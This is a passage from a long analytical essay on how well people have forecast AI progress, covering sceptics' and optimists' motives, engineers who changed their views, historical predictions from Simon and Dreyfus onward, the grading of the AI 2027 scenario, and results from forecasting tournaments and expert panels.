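Other doubters have a strict rule about evidence. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses people who distrust long chains of contestable assumptions. They had little reason to accept Bio Anchors, which estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing computing power with biological brains. METR's tests come much closer to the evidence they wanted because they measure what models actually do. People with this rule will often change their minds late, but they should do so when good measurements appear.

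### A stake in one's own skill

A programmer or mathematician who has spent twenty years becoming good at something may not want to believe that a machine will soon do it. This is a common explanation for developers' doubt, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest thing to a test is METR's first trial, in which developers overestimated how much AI was helping them. If they had been protecting their pride in their expertise, they would more likely have underestimated it. But they had volunteered for a paid study of AI, and people who feel threatened by AI may have stayed away.

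A survey could ask programmers and lawyers to forecast AI's progress in both fields. If each group were more doubtful about its own field, that might be because people doubt progress that threatens their skills, or because they know the hidden difficulties of their own job and underestimate those of other jobs. Researchers would have to compare the forecasts with what happened to tell which group had been right.

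### Judging by an old or weaker model

People who last tried AI some time ago can describe their experience truthfully and still be wrong about what it can do now. If horizons double every four months, a year-old impression is out of date by a factor of eight. Many people have also never used the strongest version available, as Chollet and colleagues noted of ChatGPT's free users.

Even two people using the same model on the same day may get very different results. Public code contains a great deal of JavaScript and very little of some specialised languages, so a model may write good JavaScript but invent commands in a specialised language. A small new program is also easier for a model to handle than a large old one. The facts about access are well supported, and they very likely affect opinion. But trying a better model would not necessarily change doubters' minds, because some have tried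 one and still doubt.

### Engineers who changed their minds, and one who did not

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, published *Human coders are still better than LLMs* in May 2025. He had been working on a difficult Redis bug with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found the model useful for discussing ideas, but he came up with the better solution himself. In January 2026 he published *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, which described his use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. With occasional guidance from him, it had fixed intermittent failures in Redis's tests and written a small C library, among other jobs. He now thought that for most projects it no longer made sense to write the code yourself, except for fun.

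Andrej Karpathy changed his working habits even faster. In October 2025 he said that coding agents had been no net help when he wrote nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot. The following January he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. He warned that the agents still made subtle conceptual errors and needed watching. His post was about programming and did not give a new date for AGI.

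In 2023, the computer scientist Donald Knuth asked ChatGPT twenty questions and decided to leave the study of such systems to others. In *Claude's Cycles*, dated 28 February 2026, he reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, about paths that visit every point of a network exactly once. His friend Filip Stappers had given Claude the problem. Claude found a construction that worked for odd sizes, and Knuth wrote the proof. He concluded that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

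Mike Judge, a software developer, tested AI tools on his own work and stayed doubtful. In *Where's the Shovelware?* (September 2025), he described estimating how long each task would take and then flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI. After six weeks, AI appeared to slow him down by a median of 21%, but he had too few tasks for the difference to be statistically significant. He also argued that if AI made programmers far more productive, there should have been a surge in new software, and he could not find one.

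Judge's method was much better than relying on memory, which misled the developers in METR's trial. But he used the tools of mid-2025, and Sanfilippo and Karpathy changed their views after trying later ones. Other mathematicians can check the construction and the proof in Knuth's account, but it concerns a single problem, and a model that solved it may have failed at many others.

Four accounts cannot show how common such changes are. People are more likely to write about changing their minds than about keeping the same opinion, and readers are more likely to share those accounts. Forecasters have published similar admissions. Ajeya Cotra, whose January predictions on Planned Obsolescence soon looked too low, titled her follow-up "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)".

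### The same scrutiny for optimists

People at AI companies often own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and the companies need investors to pay for more computing power. Safety organisations may find it easier to raise money if danger seems close. These motives could lead people to expect too much too soon, but we can't tell from a motive alone how much it changed anyone's estimate.

People can also have a financial interest in arguing against short timelines. Lovely quotes Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor and White House adviser, who dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as distracting, harmful and disproved by events. Investors who oppose regulation have a reason to say this, since fear of AGI is one argument for regulating AI companies. Sceptics can also build an audience by predicting that a bubble will burst.

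Selection affects optimists as well. Suppose 10% of engineers expect AGI by 2030 and are five times as likely as other engineers to join an AI company. They would make up 36% of new hires, before any of them had seen an unreleased model. Agreement among staff at these companies therefore partly reflects who applied.

One survey hints that AI specialists may underestimate their peers' forecasts. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own, were by 2040, and what they thought their peers would say. On average, the specialists in AI research and policy predicted that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. The gap could also have arisen because the survey attracted people who expected digital minds sooner. The question was about digital minds rather than AI progress in general, so the result is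 weak evidence about other forecasts.

Optimists also focus heavily on a few striking charts. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors as obsessed with METR's time-horizon chart, and compares it to the analyst Mary Meeker's slides, which moved markets during the internet boom. Her slides showed real growth in online business, but many investors still lost money when internet shares collapsed. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* complains that people tend to drop METR's caveats when they use its chart as evidence of general ability. The commenter adds that AI companies' growing revenue could reflect an investment bubble or useful but narrow products.

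For the same reason, a single report can have too much influence. After METR's November findings, many forecasters moved their dates earlier at the same time. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought they should have made much of this change months before, using what Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. He also worried that some were now overreacting. Some prominent optimists have instead moved their dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo led *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027. At the end of 2025 he said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, according to the Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*.

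### What a motive can tell us

A claim may be true even if the person making it has a motive to make it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a high score for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which was a good reason to want an independent test. Once ARC Prize had run one, OpenAI's interest was no longer much reason to doubt the score. The score's significance for general intelligence remained an open question, and people on both sides had motives for their answers.

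Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the evidence. Anthropic employees' reports of being 12 times as productive deserve less weight because the employees may benefit if readers believe them, but that doesn't mean they gain nothing from AI. By the same reasoning, a company's admission of failure deserves more weight than its boasts. OpenAI would presumably have preferred to report higher success rates for its agents on long tasks, so the low rates it published are unlikely to be marketing.

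## Public predictions by researchers, executives and scenario writers

Anyone can check a dated prediction against what happened, whatever the predictor's motive. Researchers and executives have made such predictions about AI since the 1950s, mostly in speeches and interviews, where nobody tracks whether predictions come true.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Allen Newell, who prepared the talk with him, had built some of the first AI programs. The published version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years:

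- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs

Only Simon's chess prediction has a clear outcome. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) dates its fulfillment to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, 40 years after the prediction instead of ten. Whether the predictions about music and theorems came true depends on what counts as "considerable" or "important". A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957, and Simon told his audience that a competent judge had found the result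 aesthetically interesting. In 1996 an automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but mathematicians could disagree about whether it was important enough.

Conversable Economist also leaves out the end of the fourth prediction. The full version covers theories in the form of "computer programs, or of qualitative statements". It was almost certain to come true, since most theories in psychology were already qualitative statements. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the full wording in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

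The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the predictions within months. Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) summarizes him as calling them incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. In his letter, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, Bellman wryly advised forecasters, "Never make negative predictions." A claim that machines will never do something is disproved the first time a machine does it, while an optimist whose deadline passes can say that success is only late. Simon never gave up his predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

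### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

In a paper for RAND written two years before Simon and Newell's 1967 deadline, Dreyfus reported that their chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Another researcher, Herbert Gelernter, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Dreyfus thought the whole field followed a pattern of early success and then unexpected difficulty, and he was right about Simon and Newell's deadline.

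He also made the much bolder claim that some kinds of thinking, such as tolerating ambiguity or telling the essential from the inessential, were impossible to program on a digital computer. He thought progress on them would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) replied to Dreyfus on behalf of the AI researchers at MIT. He found three claims in Dreyfus' work: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that programs were already close to that limit. He noted that a program had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of his papers was in press. He also asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the small machines of the 1950s had failed.

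Hubert Dreyfus treated the difficulty of translating languages and recognising faces as evidence that AI was near its limit. Ordinary digital computers now do both. They use neural networks instead of the hand-written rules he was criticising, so his admirers can say that AI had to change much as he expected. But he was wrong to claim that the digital computer itself was the obstacle.

Later writers have restated Dreyfus's claim about chess programs in a form that is easier to refute. According to the Chess.com article *MacHack Attack*, he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. But Dreyfus was describing a program's past defeat and how poorly programs played in 1965.

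### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to replace anecdotes like these with data. Two researchers had searched the literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year given a 50% chance.

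The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed much like the others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive, a finding that Sarma and colleagues repeat. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

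The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" were predictions whose *method* was marked "expert authority", which usually meant that someone had relied on intuition without giving further reasons. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by what people actually did:

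| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they now differ. The difference doesn't show that any of them was accurate. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to choose to work on it.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw: shorter predictions can be proved wrong sooner, so they are overrepresented among the failures. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains this with an invented example. In a version of that example, three people in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000 predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year ones, two twenty-year ones and one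 thirty-year one. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of the total. Failed predictions should therefore be shorter on average than the full set, even if people's habits never change. A close match between failed and new predictions doesn't show that the new ones share the faults of the old ones.

AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that they looked similar. This suggests that forecasters were not learning much over time, but the evidence is weak because most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of each other.

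The database also consists largely of people who chose to speak in public. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and added a few predictions, leaving 65. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than the public statements. The same difference appears in the field's early years. All six public predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. But Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers for a 1973 paper, and their most common answer was more than 50 years, according to MIRI, the research institute that commissioned the database. Michie seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so the answer is imprecise, but it suggests that the field as a whole was much more cautious than those who made public predictions.

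### Recent predictions, too fast and too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that most people expected too little AI progress over the previous 18 months. He makes a partial exception for the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. It is easy to find earlier predictions that were far too optimistic or far too pessimistic.

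| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Too fast** | | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Hospitals still train and hire radiologists |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla's first paid rides began in June 2025, with an employee in the car |
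| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | True of parts of Anthropic, by his account, but not of the industry |
| **Too slow** | | | |
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997 | A computer may need a hundred years to beat people at Go | 2097 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer, 2014 | "Maybe ten years" until a program beats a top professional | 2024 | 2016 |
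| Terence Tao, mathematician, November 2024 | FrontierMath will resist AI for "several years at least" | About 2027 or later | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Gary Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast | Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics is "pure fantasy" | None of its own | AI has apparently solved hundreds of open problems |

Hinton said at a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". His advice combined a claim about what AI could do with a claim about jobs. Programs have matched radiologists at spotting particular problems on scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with unusual cases. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing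 but not the direction.

Musk's deadline is less open to interpretation. He had set an earlier one in 2016, when he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. But his record is a poor guide to the technology as a whole, because Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

In March, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. That October, he said the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Critics reply that he had said "the code", without limiting it to his own company, and that the prediction failed on that reading. They also dispute what the percentage measures. An engineer who dictates every function to a model and one who leaves an agent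 alone for a day may both report that AI wrote 90% of their code. Amodei had also said in March that programmers would still need to specify what they wanted, so his prediction did not imply that 90% of their work would disappear.

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. The rule is handy, but he worked it out after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new predictions.

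The predictions about Go failed because a new method arrived. Coulom had written one of the strongest Go programs and had helped to develop the kind of search it used. Google DeepMind combined that search with neural networks and beat the world's best players within two years of his estimate. He knew the existing programs as well as anyone, but that could not tell him when someone would find the missing piece. (He did add that he disliked making predictions.)

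When FrontierMath came out, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. Tao had looked at only a few of them, and the full set varied a lot in difficulty, so his remark fits the hardest problems better than the average one. Even so, models reached 94% in 22 months, much sooner than his "several years at least".

OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. Few people foresaw this, though Todd says that Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem was 2054, and Todd himself had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the solution, which could take several years, so the strongest version of Schmidt's case is still unsettled. But the hundreds of other results are enough to make "pure fantasy"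 look badly wrong.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, makes numerical predictions for specific dates that anyone can check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if actual progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 if it is half as fast.

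The simplest way to calculate one is:

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it actually took

In the scenario, the leading companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, which gives a pace of 2/6, or 0.33. Of the four predictions in this table, reality kept up only with the one about revenue:

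| | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including one that AI personal assistants would appear but struggle to find many users.

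The 65% figure depends partly on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this gave computing too much weight, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. If progress on the seven computing predictions had matched the predicted pace, and progress on the other eight, two in each of four categories, had been half as fast as predicted, the plain average would be 73% and the average across categories 60%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* defends averaging by category by arguing that the main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing will achieve, and that other measures track this more directly.

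The time-horizon prediction has two grades because the scenario's supporting material contained two versions of it. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model in which AI progressed as fast as in the scenario. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw that graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the project told them, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

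Another low grade was for how much AI speeds up software research. By the end of 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the speedup was about what they had originally believed it was at the start of the scenario, but they had also decided that their starting figure was too high. According to a reply to an article on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, the low grade mostly reflects this revision, not slow growth. The 80% grade for company finances, according to the same reply, is an average of valuation, which was behind, and revenue, which was ahead.

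*Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outsider, calls the SWE-bench prediction "remarkably close". It credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in September 2025, a score Anthropic obtained by giving the model extra computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted only the 74.5% that Claude Opus 4.1 had scored by the summer, up from a starting point of 72%, and called progress surprisingly slow.

The scenario's 2027 events begin about 21 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would begin after about 32 months (21/0.65), in December 2027, and end around mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they shifted this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They have since moved their forecasts earlier.

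By July 2026 they had more data and put the pace at about 75%. A later assessment by the project, which Todd cites, gives 70–90%, depending on which measures one includes and how one combines them. That assessment dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction, which had done badly, so the rise from 65% partly reflects a change in what the project was grading. Revenue is furthest ahead of the scenario. Todd compares the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest company in September 2026 with about $65 billion at Anthropic. But the project found no sign of the centralised Chinese AI programme that the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

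### Why collections of predictions mislead

Piet Hut's 1997 prediction that computers might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go and Elon Musk's 2019 prediction of a million robotaxis by 2020 are famous because they missed by so much. If writers are ten times as likely to repeat a failed prediction as a successful one, then in a field where 80% of predictions come true, only 29% of the ones they repeat will be correct. Sceptics can list many failed promises about self-driving cars, and optimists many things that people wrongly said computers would never do, but these lists don't show which mistake is more common.

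Successful predictions can be over-sampled too. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" and then lists exceptions. The US limited chip exports to China in 2022, about two years earlier than he had predicted, and AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy that same year, about three years earlier than he had predicted. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not materialise. The forecast was impressive, but many people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and readers went back to his because it had done well. *AI 2027* is a better test of his judgement because people were following it before the results came in.

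*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* examines eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. After two years, it rates three as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four have no result yet, with two rated as open and two as too early to grade. Vague wording leaves the grader too much freedom, but the scorecard does specify in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

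Some forecasters judge their own vague predictions strictly. In 2023 Jessica Taylor published a word puzzle that language models could not solve. *2025 in AI predictions* records that she expected that by 2025 they might solve that exact puzzle but would probably still fail at "something nearby that's easy for humans". She could have defended the prediction by searching for a similar puzzle that models still failed to solve, but she marked it false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

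Scenarios raise a further difficulty, because their dates may not be the forecaster's median. Todd describes *AI 2027* as a modal forecast, meaning that it depicts the single most likely course of events. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances of arriving in each year:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving that year | 5% | 20% | 15% | 8% | 6% | 46% |
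| Chance of having arrived | 5% | 25% | 40% | 48% | 54% | |

This forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2027, but the median is 2030. A scenario set in 2027 would accurately represent the forecaster's single best guess, even though the forecaster gives a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing the scenario. Lifland's own median for the full automation of coding was in the early 2030s when he graded the scenario in February 2026. If coding is not fully automated by the end of 2027, the scenario will have been wrong about the date, but how wrong each writer was will depend on the probability he had given to that outcome.

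## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels with known outcomes

Organisers of forecasting contests set the questions in advance and count everyone's answers, whereas a list of famous predictions contains only the ones its compiler chose. Only a handful of contests have included questions about AI and run long enough to have results.

### Steinhardt's first round

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned a contest in August 2021 through the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. One of the benchmarks, MATH, was a set of competition problems that his research group had compiled. The forecasters gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check how often the results fell inside the ranges they had thought likely.

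He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022):

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. A model called Minerva passed 50% in 2022, so nearly all the progress they had expected over four years came in the first year.

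Minerva's score came out on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly an accident of timing, but the forecasters had given almost no probability to a score that was about to appear.

The contest's design partly excuses the forecasters. The prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that without this limit the MMLU result might have fallen inside his range, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the range. The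 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, which means Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher.

A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out a precedent. The best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. Someone who had collected a few such histories would have assigned a higher probability to a jump.

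### Whether the second round corrected the error

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The best scores that June were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and somewhat underestimated it on MMLU. Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' forecasts, did slightly better than he did.

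The MATH result fell within the new range given by Hypermind's forecasters, but the MMLU result was again far above their range. They had less excuse for the MMLU miss this time, because Steinhardt had written publicly that their median of 72.5% looked too low. He pointed out that just combining two existing methods would give about 74.2%, and the forecasters had another month to change their median. One participant suspected that less informed people had stayed close to the current score because Hypermind displayed it. Another reader asked whether some of the forecasts were left over from the year before.

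So the first round taught some people something, but the second is a weak test of how much they learned. Both 2023 results came from GPT-4, which researchers had trained further for the MATH test, so a forecaster who was right about GPT-4 would probably have been right about both. The MMLU answer also existed before the public could see it, and one participant stayed out of that question after learning GPT-4's score many months before its release.

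In his published reasoning, Steinhardt listed the improvements he could foresee on MATH, such as better prompting and more training data. He found it easy to imagine that they would add 14 points. The actual gain was about 19 points. His estimate was low partly because he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. His final forecast was more accurate than this estimate because he had also looked at the overall trend. Forecasters who add up only the improvements they can name will tend to underestimate progress, because they will miss some that matter.

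He also changed his mind about experts. After the first round he had guessed, mostly from informal conversations, that machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. The second year's formal forecasts suggested the reverse, and he thought this was partly because researchers put less effort into estimates they give in casual conversation.

### Four surprises in the 2022 tournament

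The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. One of the four was about QuALITY, a benchmark that tests the understanding of long texts. The last was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

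| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

To judge how bad these numbers are, it helps to know what a good forecaster would have scored. Suppose each figure is the probability of progress at least as fast as what happened, which seems the natural reading. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures would then be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and would average about 50% over many questions. Four questions are few, so luck could pull the average down a long way. If the questions are independent and s is the sum of the four probabilities, the chance that a calibrated forecaster would get a sum of s or less (for s up to 1) is:

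s⁴ / 24

The chance is about 4% for the domain experts (s = 0.985) and about 0.1% for the superforecasters (s = 0.389). The true chances are higher, because one strong model can raise several scores at once. Even so, bad luck is a much more plausible explanation for the experts' results than for the superforecasters'.

Some participants had reason to expect faster progress. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* quotes one who had read Steinhardt's first results and took them as a warning not to underestimate progress again. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, a few points above what Minerva scored that summer. They raised their forecasts in the later stage but still gave the eventual result less than a 10% chance.

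### Why the experts did not win overall

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

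The climate questions suggest why the experts' advantage on AI disappeared. Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters did:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

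On air capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times the actual result and the experts' was 60 times. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists, so their errors were smaller on AI and larger on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or both fields may attract optimists, but four AI questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

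Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. Always predicting no change will score very well on questions such as whether a country will use a nuclear weapon. It would have done very badly on MATH, so the rule's good average is no reason to apply it to AI benchmarks.

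Median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that they did somewhat better than the no-change rule, and none that they beat trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts helps when people err in different directions. Suppose five people predict scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. If the true score is 52, they are wrong by 12.4 points on average, but their median is wrong by only 2. If the true score is 80, their average error and the median's error are both 30 points. On the AI questions, most participants leaned the same way, which is when a median helps least.

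The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose views on long-term risks to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and those views. People who did well on the 38 resolved questions were about as likely as anyone else to think that humanity faced grave danger by 2100.

### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, is newer, and most of its forecasts have not reached their deadlines. In October 2026 Todd compared several of them with what happened. The table also includes figures from the institute's reports, including *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

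| Question | Deadline | Forecast | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% or 53% by about the end of 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | Below 32% for most panellists | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
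| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | End of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast of 32% was Todd's own, and he describes himself as more optimistic than most of the panel. He also expected the score to reach 97% in 2030, but it came within three points of that more than three years early.

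The median expert on the panel expected time horizons to grow more slowly than they had recently. The Forecasting Research Institute had quoted panellists a horizon of 1.5 hours in April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At the recent pace of a doubling every four months, the horizon would reach a little over six hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

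Panellists were closer on the use of AI at work. The result, 5.7%, was less than two percentage points above the forecast and within the range Todd had given. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and according to Todd there hasn't been one.

### Two results for one programming test

The panel's organisers and Todd disagree about how badly the experts missed on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the third-quarter 2025 problem set after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, but does not name the model or the problem set.

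According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33%. Solving eight would give 53%, so Todd's figure could be another model's score on a set of the same size. It could also come from a different quarter's problems, since the set changes over time. No published source confirms either explanation.

Both figures are well above 14%, so the experts' median was too low whichever is right. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, because the question is about the best score. But on a test this small, 14% means about two problems. The models exceeded the forecast by three problems on the institute's figure and by six on Todd's. The same reader noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those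 models had solved together.

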